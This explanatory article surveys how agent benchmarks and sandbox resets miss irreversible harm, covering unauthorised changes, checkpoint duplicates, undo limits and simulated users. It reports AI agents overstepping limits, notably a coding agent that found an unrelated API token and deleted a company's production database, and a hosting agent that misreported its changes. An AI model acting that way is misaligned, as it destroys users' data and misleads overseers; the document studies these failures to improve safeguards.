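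Each SABench task lists the changes that the user has authorised, plus a few routine bookkeeping changes. SABench compares this list with the changes the agent made, and counts any change not on the list as a violation. Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included at least one violation. In about half of the runs with violations, the unauthorised change was visible to people outside the company.

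Even among runs that SABench counted as successful, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the agent should have asked a question before acting. SABench sets no goal for some of these tasks, so it counts them as successful automatically. Among successful runs with clear requests, the figure was 4.1%, which is a fairer estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also makes an unauthorised change.

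Instructions that required confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13–17 percentage points. Asking the agent to preview its changes lowered that share by less, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one model. A benchmark that measured only success would have shown that these safeguards lowered it, but not that they reduced unauthorised changes.

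SABench scores an agent on its tool calls, so it can detect an unnecessary email the agent sends. It would miss an email that a live service sends automatically in response to an authorised change, unless the testers had built that email into the mock.

### Why testers still use mocks

Mocks are cheap, repeatable, and safe. Testing the 281 customer-support tools on live systems could have changed real customers' data, and many such systems have no separate test environment.

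Checking mocks against real services can make them more accurate. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, built imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, and compared them with 169 recorded exchanges from real accounts. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of error, including calls that changed the wrong things and responses that contained more detail than the real ones. They also documented 65 quirks of the real services. These checks covered the content of responses and the changes that calls make, but not lost replies or two people editing the same file.

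Testers can add such faults deliberately. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) combines real file operations with an imitation web server, and adds faults that differ in how they respond to retries. For example, a timeout clears up half the time, while a corrupted response stays corrupted. LIMBO and UndoBench also use simulated services, so testers can drop the reply to the same request hundreds of times without charging anyone. Mocked tools have also sometimes given useful predictions of live behaviour.

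But a mock with added faults shows only how an agent or safeguard behaves once a fault occurs. To estimate harm in live use, a developer also needs to know how often the fault occurs:

duplicates per write = probability of the fault × probability of a duplicate when it occurs

LIMBO reports that 56% of delayed requests led to duplicates. If one write in 1,000 were delayed, an agent would create about 56 duplicates in every 100,000 writes. If only one in 100,000 were delayed, it would create fewer than one. These fault rates are illustrative. A developer would have to measure the real rate from the live service's records, including changes that the service saved after the agent's request timed out.

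## Why does resetting the test environment hide irreversible harm?

Even if a sandbox's tools behaved exactly like live ones, the tester could still put everything back afterwards. A test harness, the software that runs an agent through a set of tasks, usually repeats this cycle:

1. Load a saved copy of the environment, such as a shop's customer and order files.
2. Give the agent a task and let it work until it finishes or runs out of steps.
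3. Compare the final state of the environment with the correct one and record a score.
4. Discard the changes and load the saved copy again for the next run.

Resetting lets testers compare two safeguards on identical tasks and keeps one run's mistakes from affecting the next. Resetting is harder on real devices. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a complete reset of a mobile device takes several minutes, so its training software only returns to the home screen after each task and does a full reset occasionally. Even a full reset cannot remove a social media post that the agent has published.

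### What a reset hides

Some harm appears only when the results of several tasks add up. Suppose a shop allows each customer one goodwill credit a month. A customer asks for a credit in ten separate conversations that month, and the agent grants all ten because it never checks for earlier ones. The shop gives away nine credits it should have refused. If the same conversations are tested in a sandbox that resets after each one, the reset erases the earlier credit, so all ten runs pass.

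Leftovers add up too. Suppose an agent forgets to revoke temporary access after 1% of its tasks, and nobody else revokes it. Then, after n tasks:

expected number of accounts left open = 0.01 × n

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

After 200 tasks, the shop can expect two open accounts, with an 87% chance of at least one. A harness that resets after each task would report a 99% pass rate. The agent's own records can cause a similar problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, gives the example of a stored credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse. Tests that start the agent afresh each time would miss this problem because the agent never holds an old credential.

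A reset also hides harm that the agent repairs before the harness scores the run. An agent might publish a customer list on a public page, notice the mistake, and take the page down. The final state is correct, but in live use someone may already have copied the list.

Li's LIMBO environment counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. In one LIMBO experiment, four models without added safeguards completed the task in nearly all runs with a fault, but performed every action exactly once in only 72%. Repaired duplicates don't account for the whole gap, because a run could count as completed with extra copies still in place. A stricter check of the final state would catch those copies but still miss the refunded charge.

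Finally, the score doesn't measure the cost or delay of recovery. The harness restores everything in step 4, and no customer waits for money or needs an apology. If testers judge an undo feature by reloading the saved copy, they guarantee that s, the probability that a block or reversal takes effect in time, equals 1.

### Internal state and world state

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal state from the state of the world. The internal state consists of the conversation so far and what the agent has learned from it, and software can always restore it by cutting the conversation back to an earlier point. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside the conversation, which often nobody can fully undo. The paper sorts actions into four classes according to what remains possible afterwards.

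| Class | Examples | Cost if the action turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only (they call it "idempotent") | Reading a file, querying a database | None, because nothing changed |
| Reversible | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small, because an exact inverse exists |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Always some cost, such as a correction or a cancellation fee |
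| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | Nobody can fully put it right |

They conclude that once the agent has acted, a better model or planner cannot remove the harm in the last two rows. This follows from the definitions, so the conclusion's practical value depends on putting each action in the right class. An action's class can also change with circumstances. For example, deleting a new file exactly reverses its creation only if nobody has opened the file in the meantime.

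Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ = (read-only tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

A tester who can reload the whole environment can reverse the effects of every tool, so ρ is effectively 1, even if the same tools would give 0.25 in live use. Zhai and colleagues also argue that when an agent takes n actions, we should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n of them to cause unavoidable harm if they prove wrong. This doesn't follow in general, because ρ counts tools rather than calls. An agent with many irreversible tools may rarely use them, and irreversible calls were rare on Anthropic's platform.

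One experiment shows why starting over is a bigger problem outside a sandbox. Partway through a task, a simulated user changed the request in a way that conflicted with a compensable action (one whose effects a later action can offset) that the agent had already taken. One method went back only to the first conflicting action, while another undid everything and started over. With DeepSeek-V3, the results were of similar quality (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). But starting over discarded an average of 11.4 completed actions per run, compared with 0.8, and needed 3.4 actions to undo or compensate for earlier ones, also compared with 0.8. The tools were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show what these actions would cost a real business or whether they would work.

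Agents don't seem to take extra care with actions they cannot reverse. After an unclear error in LIMBO, models repeated an irreversible action, such as sending an email, without checking first in 9.6% of runs. The rate for reversible actions was 6.3%, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Restoring a live agent

Developers also use checkpoints, or saved states, in live agents. A checkpoint lets an agent continue after a crash, wait for a person's approval, or go back when a user wants to undo something. Restoring one brings back the agent's internal state but doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world. If an agent pays a supplier and then returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of the payment, but the supplier still has the money.

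Existing rewind features reverse only some of an agent's effects. According to Google's *Rewind sessions for agents*, a guide to its Agent Development Kit, the model "effectively forgets" the undone requests, although they remain in a log that developers can read. Developers have to restore any outside systems themselves. According to Anthropic, rewinding in Claude Code restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but doesn't undo changes made by command-line commands or most edits by subagents (helper agents working on part of the task).

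Making an agent forget more thoroughly can make the problem worse. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores an agent's long-term memory so that the agent behaves as if later events had never happened. That is useful for removing a false fact, but an agent should not forget a payment it made. Su and colleagues exclude outside services from their system's scope. The four other rollback features they compare it with cover only memory, sessions or web navigation.

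*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how restoring a checkpoint affects actions that an agent has already completed. The agent duplicated the action in all 10 runs in which the software restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without restoring, which is strong evidence that restoring caused the duplicates. The test used one model, simulated services and checkpoints placed just before the action, so it doesn't show how often duplicates occur in live use.

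Idempotency keys prevent such duplicates only if the repeated request carries the original key, which a restored agent may no longer have. Li suggests that the software around the model should keep one key for each intended action. The software must store the key outside the checkpoint so that it survives a restore.

### What correct resumption requires

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, defines six properties that software should have when it restores an agent:

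- It continues from the last saved state.
- It carries out each external action at most once, unless the user deliberately asks for a new branch.
- If the user goes back and gives a different answer, it acts on the new answer.
- It refuses to save invalid data.
- It uses each approval only once.
- It makes the same recovery decision whenever the saved record is the same.

Khan tested five widely used agent frameworks. Most of the tests used fixed scripts instead of language models, so that a model's choices could not affect the outcome. The scripts stopped a task partway through, restored it, and counted how often each external action ran.

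| Framework | Did completed work run again? |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes after a crash, no after a pause for approval |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes with one of two methods, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | Yes with both of its restore features, one of which promises otherwise |
| pydantic-graph | No, but it could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat | No |

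The CrewAI result shows how a check of the final state can miss a repeated action. In one test, the first step finished and the second crashed. When CrewAI restored the workflow, it restarted the counter from its starting value and ran the first step again. The counter ended at 11, the correct answer, so only the count of external actions revealed the repeat. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the workflow's records looked right.

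Khan ran LangGraph with three storage options, the computer's memory and the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL. With each one, a script approved an action, returned to the same checkpoint and refused it, but LangGraph still applied the earlier approval. A confirmation prompt would therefore be of little use to someone who went back to change their answer. In a related test with two Claude models, LangGraph also reused the first answer in all 80 runs.

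An approved action could also run twice if two processes resumed the same paused task at once. This happened in all 10 repetitions on each of the two databases. In a larger test with 2 to 16 processes at a time, 400 approvals led to 2,628 actions. A test that delivers approvals one after another would miss this, because sending the same approval again after a task had finished did nothing on any of the three backends. Khan's results apply to particular versions of the software from July 2026 and don't show how often these failures happen in practice.

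Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offer any form of rollback. Those 27 include works that restore an agent's memory, compensate for a half-finished workflow, or undo an effect on an outside service, which is the rarest of the three. Ding and colleagues also note that τ-bench and AppWorld, a similar benchmark with simulated apps, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could undo a wrong one.

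### Tests that reveal lasting harm

One improvement is to keep a permanent log of external effects where neither the agent nor a reset can change it. LIMBO scores each run from such a log. For every required effect, it counts how many times the service carried it out (x) and how many of those effects remain at the end (ℓ). If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, then x = 2 and ℓ = 1. A score based on the final state uses only ℓ, so it misses the duplicate charge, which LIMBO records because it also uses x.

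Testers can also score the environment after every tool call. The agent that briefly published a customer list would then fail every check made while the list was public, and the harness could record how long that lasted. But some temporary states, such as a half-edited order, are harmless. Testers therefore need to separate rules that must hold throughout a run from those that apply only at the end.

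Some benchmarks already evaluate the whole run. *HINTBench* (2026) labels each risky step and its type of risk. *AgentCanary* (2026) scores safe outcomes, security awareness and usefulness separately, so it can distinguish an agent that never tried a dangerous action from one that tried but was stopped by a safeguard.

Neither a log nor step-by-step scoring would settle the goodwill-credit example. After a reset, even a careful agent would find no earlier credits, so testers have to leave the credits in place and run the conversations in sequence. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. It runs the same tasks with and without resets and subtracts one score from the other:

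effect of persistence = score with persistent state − score with resets

That benchmark measures how well agents do research, and the effect varied widely across agents and types of task. Safeguard testers could do the same subtraction using the amount of harm instead of the score.

They would also need to decide what carries over. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), which uses the game Minecraft, lets an agent keep its tools and resources from one stage to the next. In a separate test, it resets the game world, and the agent keeps only what it has saved from experience. A test that resets the world can show whether an agent learns from a mistake, but only the first kind of test can show whether the mistake's consequences build up.

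Sequences cost more to run and are harder to interpret. An early error can spoil every later task, so 50 tasks in one sequence provide less independent evidence than 50 separate runs. Testers can compensate by running many sequences, varying the task order, and resetting only between sequences.

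## Which real services let an agent preview or undo an action?

Outside a sandbox, nobody can reload the saved copy, so an agent can undo an action only where the live service offers a way back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration, which means returning to the state before the action:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made just before the action.
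- The agent or its user has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A private file with a saved copy can meet all three conditions. A log of a mistaken payment meets only the first, because it records the earlier balance but doesn't enable anyone to take the money back.

Where exact restoration is impossible, a compensating action may still reach an acceptable result. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem gave this idea its standard form in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They were concerned with database transactions that run for a long time. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses, so a long one holds up everybody else. Their solution was to split it into short transactions T₁, T₂, … Tₙ that take effect immediately, and to pair each with a compensating transaction C. If a later step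 fails after step j has finished, the database runs:

T₁, T₂, … Tⱼ, Cⱼ, … C₂, C₁

Suppose a travel agent books a flight and a hotel, and then finds no rental car. Compensating transactions cancel the hotel and then the flight. The seat is free again, but in the meantime another traveler may have seen that the flight was full and booked elsewhere.

### How many tools can an agent undo?

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools on 20 servers into five "Reversibility Classes". The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

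| Class | What recovery is possible | Suggested policy for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
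| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the action or compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in the least reversible class and only 31 (15%) let an agent restore the previous state exactly. These percentages don't measure how often agents call each tool, and agents may rarely call the irreversible ones, as is the case on Anthropic's platform.

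The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them, and agreed with the draft label on 75. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Sufi moved 67 tools to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one. Only one of the 31 sampled tools labelled restorable kept that label, compared with 30 of the 34 labelled irreversible. The 57% figure is therefore rough and, judging by the review, more likely to be too low than too high.

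Some disagreements came from automatic notifications. The study normally classes a change as reversible if someone can undo the change itself, even if the service also notifies people about it. A reviewer who counts the notification as part of the action will consider many more tools irreversible.

An agent usually cannot look up whether a tool's actions can be undone. MCP lets developers flag a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems, but the flags don't cover the time limit for reversing an action, the cost or who may do it. Waghmare and Sufi used the flags to sort 481 tools into their own classes, and 118 tools ended up in a different class from their draft label. For 20 of those, the draft label called for approval, but an agent relying on the flags would have acted without asking.

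The classes also didn't reduce the number of interruptions. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, a guard that combined the classes with a check for data leaving the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a guard that asked before every write.

### Undo can erase a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of these reversals work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the test software tried to undo the agent's edit in three ways. The first method restored the saved copy, which removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's in all four versions of the file. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's edit in place. The third compared the original, the agent's version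 and the current version, and removed only the agent's edit, but it aborted when both edits were on the same line.

Undoing an agent's change to a database can also delete other people's work. In one case, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that compared the two states would have counted the undo as a success.

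The usual Git command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, because the colleague had committed after the agent. The colleague's file remained on disk.

These small local tests show that a tester has to check both whether undo removed the mistake and whether everything people did afterwards is still there. A sandbox where the agent works alone can't reveal the second problem, because it contains no later work to lose. Waghmare and Sufi chose the tests to check particular claims about recovery, so the results don't measure how often undo destroys later work.

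### What common services offer

According to official documentation, services differ widely in what they let an agent preview or undo, and for how long. Three of the features below are from Railway, a cloud hosting company, and are described in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), its *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The time limits for email recall come from Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for Message Recall feature in Exchange Online*.

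| Feature | What it does | For how long | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email recall in Microsoft's Exchange Online | Removes a sent message from recipients' mailboxes | 365 days by default; administrators can choose from 5 minutes to 10 years | Most mail to other organisations |
| Cancelling a card refund at Stripe | Stops some refunds | A short period | Agents that use the API, because only a person in the dashboard can cancel |
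| Delayed deletion at Railway | Brings back a deleted storage volume (a virtual disk) | 48 hours | Data lost in other ways, such as by emptying a table |
| Staged changes at Railway | Lists proposed infrastructure changes before they take effect | Until someone deploys or discards them | Commands that go straight to the API |
| Point-in-time recovery for Railway's Postgres databases | Creates a copy of the database as it was at a chosen moment | About 4 weeks | Anything from before the customer turned it on |

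Email recall can work in a test within one organisation but fail with customers outside it. Microsoft says recall works inside the cloud mailbox and can remove even read messages, unless an administrator disables this. A Microsoft notice reproduced on the IT site Petri gives a usual success rate above 95% for recipients inside the sender's organisation. Recall did not work for recipients elsewhere as of May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026). The planned extension is off by default, and it works only if the receiving organisation has put the sender on an approved list, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*.

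A developer who tested email recall between two mailboxes at one company would see it succeed nearly every time. It would almost never work for an agent that sent a customer the wrong invoice, because the sender has no authority over the customer's mailbox. Even a successful recall can't undo the recipient having already read the message.

Recovering deleted cloud data depends as much on where the backups are stored as on the time limit. According to Railway's Postgres guide, wiping a volume also deletes its backups, and only copies that the customer has exported elsewhere survive the deletion of the volume or project. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups separate from the volume, so a customer can use them to restore a deleted volume. Undoing a deletion may not reverse all its effects. According to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and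 Workflows*, users of its image-recognition software have 30 days to restore a deleted project, but deleting it immediately cancels any training jobs in progress.

Railway has two main ways to restore a database, and only point-in-time recovery keeps the data people have entered since the mistake. It builds a second database while the original keeps running, and the customer can copy the lost rows back into the original. Restoring a volume backup takes less work, but it replaces the live data with the older version and removes any newer backups.

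An agent may also be unable to use a database's own undo. SQL databases let a program cancel a group of changes with the command ROLLBACK, but only before the program makes them final. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made every change final before returning its response, so an agent that saw from the response that a change was wrong could no longer cancel it with ROLLBACK.

A documented undo can also fail when someone needs it. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes following Railway's restore procedure and getting a new volume that never connected to the database. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data by another method. Railway's guide advises customers to practise restoring a backup and record how long it takes and how old the restored data is.

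Previews are more reliable in one respect, because a discarded change leaves nothing to repair. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, Railway customer danniel-porto (2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a database. The agent had wrongly told the customer that it had replaced the volume. According to an automated support reply, both changes had the status "Discarded" and had never taken effect, so the preview had prevented the loss.

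### Why a preview can be wrong by the time the action runs

A preview shows what an action would do if the system stayed the same. If someone changes the system before the action runs, the result may differ from what the user approved.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers running a company's services. One agent found three services running a faulty version of their software. Before it repaired them, a second agent set up a fourth service by copying the settings of one of the three. The first agent then repaired the services on its list and reported success, leaving the fourth with the faulty version. A preview based on that list would have been accurate when the agent drew it up but incomplete a few seconds later.

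Waiting for approval makes this worse. If relevant changes happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour, then after t hours:

chance that the preview is out of date = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose a relevant change happens once every ten hours on average, so λ = 0.1 per hour. A user who approves within a minute has about a 0.2% chance of approving an outdated preview. If the request waits 12 hours overnight, the chance is about 70%. These numbers are illustrative, but λ is zero in a sandbox that only the agent can change. A live service can recheck the important facts as part of the write, as the fact-checking guard in ShiftGuard did.

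A preview can also omit effects from the start. Railway's staged changes can list the removal of a database, but the list covers only Railway's own infrastructure. It wouldn't show the effects on a customer's unfinished booking or on a partner's software that reads from that database.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane describes these steps:

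1. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when a login credential didn't match.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
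4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The volume contained the live customer data, and deleting it took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but a preview naming the production database could have corrected such a guess.

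Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and that PocketOS restored the newest backup it could, which was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping those customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still paying through Stripe but had no accounts in the restored database.

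Railway also says it keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database with all of the customer's data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's April 27 post confirming the recovery.

The deletion was therefore reversible, but PocketOS had to rely on Railway's staff, because only they had the authority to restore the recorded data. The University of Cambridge's technical guidance makes a similar distinction between everyday recovery, which users can often do themselves, and disaster recovery from backups. By the time the data was restored, the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday without it.

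Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API command and learned in a support thread that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A test of the dashboard's undo would have correctly shown that it worked, but that result would not have applied to the agent's deletion, which went through the API.

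Crane also quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose first reaction was that this should not be possible and "We have evals for this." Cooper may have meant the tests of Railway's own agent, which Abdelwahab says run continuously on realistic cases. That agent has a fixed set of tools and stages destructive changes for review, so tests of it could not cover an outside agent with a stray token.

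After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so the new delay would have been long enough. It might not help with a mistake that takes longer to notice, such as deleting an archive that nobody opens for a week. It also covers only deletion. According to *Volume data loss*, a customer whose tables were empty but whose volume was intact learned in a later support thread that there was no automatic snapshot to restore.

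Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make this choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Railway promised to revise the process.

Secondary reports are less reliable about the outcome. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports the recovery but wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Both report a 30-hour outage. Crane gives 30 hours as the time PocketOS had been waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data, and by then its customers were working again from the old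 backup.

### Building reversal into tools

Some researchers want every tool to have its own undo. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) propose a command-line program that carries out requests in ordinary language. Whenever a command changed a file, NaSh would save the old version in a separate layer, so the user could keep working and still undo that command much later. To protect later work, it would give each file a version number and warn the user if another command had changed the file since.

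That design covers only the user's own computer. For outside services, Gyawali and colleagues suggest that developers write an "undo stub" for each operation, a matching routine that reverses it. The service would also return an "undo context" with each response, stating the conditions for reversal, such as a deadline. When one service relies on others, the user needs the earliest deadline among them:

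deadline for undoing the whole action = min(d₁, d₂, … dₙ)

For example, if a trip includes a hotel that accepts cancellations until Friday and a car that must be cancelled by Wednesday, the agent can undo the whole trip only until Wednesday. The NaSh paper presents a design and includes no experiments. Service providers would also have to write and maintain its undo stubs.

CoAgent, by contrast, is a working system. Lyu and colleagues built it for several agents that work on the same live systems at once, and each of its tools has three parts:

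1. Prepare saves whatever a reversal will need. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the structure and all the rows.
2. Execute carries out the action.
3. Reverse is a script that uses the saved material to put things back.

The order matters because deleting the database destroys the information needed to restore it. CoAgent discards the saved material when the agent's session ends, so a user who discovers a mistake the following week can't use it to undo the action.

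Across 71 tasks on a Kubernetes cluster, a separate AI agent wrote 12 tools for CoAgent that make changes, and all 12 had a reverse script that could run. In another test, pairs of agents worked on ten tasks designed to make them interfere with each other. Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly, while CoAgent's results were within about 5% of those from running the agents one after the other. But CoAgent used reversal in this test to put the agents' changes in the right order, so the result doesn't show how well it would repair a mistaken action.

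Both designs leave out payments and external email. Gyawali and colleagues expect that some services will be able to reverse an action but not its payment, and that others will offer no reversal. Lyu and colleagues mark external email and payments as unrecoverable when they register the tools. No tool, however well written, can save a copy of what a customer knows or give the sender control of another company's bank account, so these actions fail the second and third conditions for restoration.

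Software can delay actions it can't undo. CoAgent holds back an unrecoverable action until every agent earlier in the planned order has finished, so that the action doesn't rely on information that is about to change. Gmail's undo feature also works by delay, waiting up to 30 seconds before sending a message. A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it also makes a customer wait longer for a correct refund.

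## How do real users behave differently from scripted ones?

Previews, delays and confirmation prompts prevent harm only if someone notices the mistake and refuses the action. In the model of prevented harm, r is the probability that the person who receives a safeguard's flag responds correctly. In τ-bench and the benchmarks that followed it, a language model simulates that person.

Each τ-bench task includes a written instruction for the simulated user. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The test then runs like this:

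1. The test software gives the instruction to a language model and tells it to play the customer.
2. The model writes an opening message. The agent sees the message but not the instruction.
3. The agent looks up the order, asks a question or proposes a change.
4. The model receives the agent's message, along with the instruction and the earlier conversation, and writes the customer's reply.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that the customer is finished.

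The instruction also specifies that if the shop has no full-size, backlit keyboard with clicky switches, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. A real customer might not have thought about that until the agent brought it up.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people doing each task. Participants read the task's instruction, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then rated it. Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

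To compare the two, they averaged six scores into an index from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) ÷ 6

D1 to D4 cover four kinds of behaviour, each based on several measured habits. If a habit has the value M for the simulator and H for people, then:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity of about 48. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

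The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given (D2) | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification (D3) | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
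| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | 74.3 | 97.4 |

Communication style and ratings account for about two-thirds of the difference. The simulator matched people on the agent's success rate almost as closely as one group of people matched another. The score for reactions to errors is less reliable because the software counted angry words and changes of plan in all the user's messages without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

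People were terser and less cooperative than the simulators. They wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators tended to offer more details at the start. When something went wrong, they more often suggested an alternative, while people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o gave its name and postcode in a full sentence, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages. The person wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273", couldn't identify the order when asked, and needed eight messages.

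The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an "easy mode". The rate reached 77.8%, though the typical overestimate was smaller than that maximum suggests. Real customers may also be harder to serve than these participants, who had no money at stake. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants didn't play their role well enough, which may have removed some of the carelessness an agent would meet in live use.

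### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a similar comparison. They first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the results. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

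The comparison with people used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times it succeeded, from none to five, in five runs with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. With American participants as customers, the agent did better than with the simulator on the hardest tasks and worse on some easier ones. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five.

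Part of this pattern could appear even with a perfect simulator. The agent was probably unlucky on some of the tasks it failed five times in a row, so it would do better on them in new runs with any user. Luck is a poorer explanation for the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because the agent's average across all retail tasks was above 60%. Still, each level had only three tasks.

The simulator also matched some groups of English speakers better than others. Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's predictions were off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Because Seshadri and colleagues selected participants by race and dialect together, they can't tell how much of the difference comes from dialect.

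Countries could be compared only for participants aged 18 to 34. In that age group, the simulator's error was largest for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 18.9 points each, and smallest for speakers of Standard American English, at 13.0. The differences in success rates between countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues mostly found that simulators made the agent look better, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The two teams used different agents, tasks, participants and definitions of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues based difficulty on the agent's average success across all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator would have affected their results less.

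Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators wrote messages of similar average length, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that people wrote far more very short messages than simulators did. Both findings can be true if people mix very short messages with long ones. The two teams agree that simulators are too polite.

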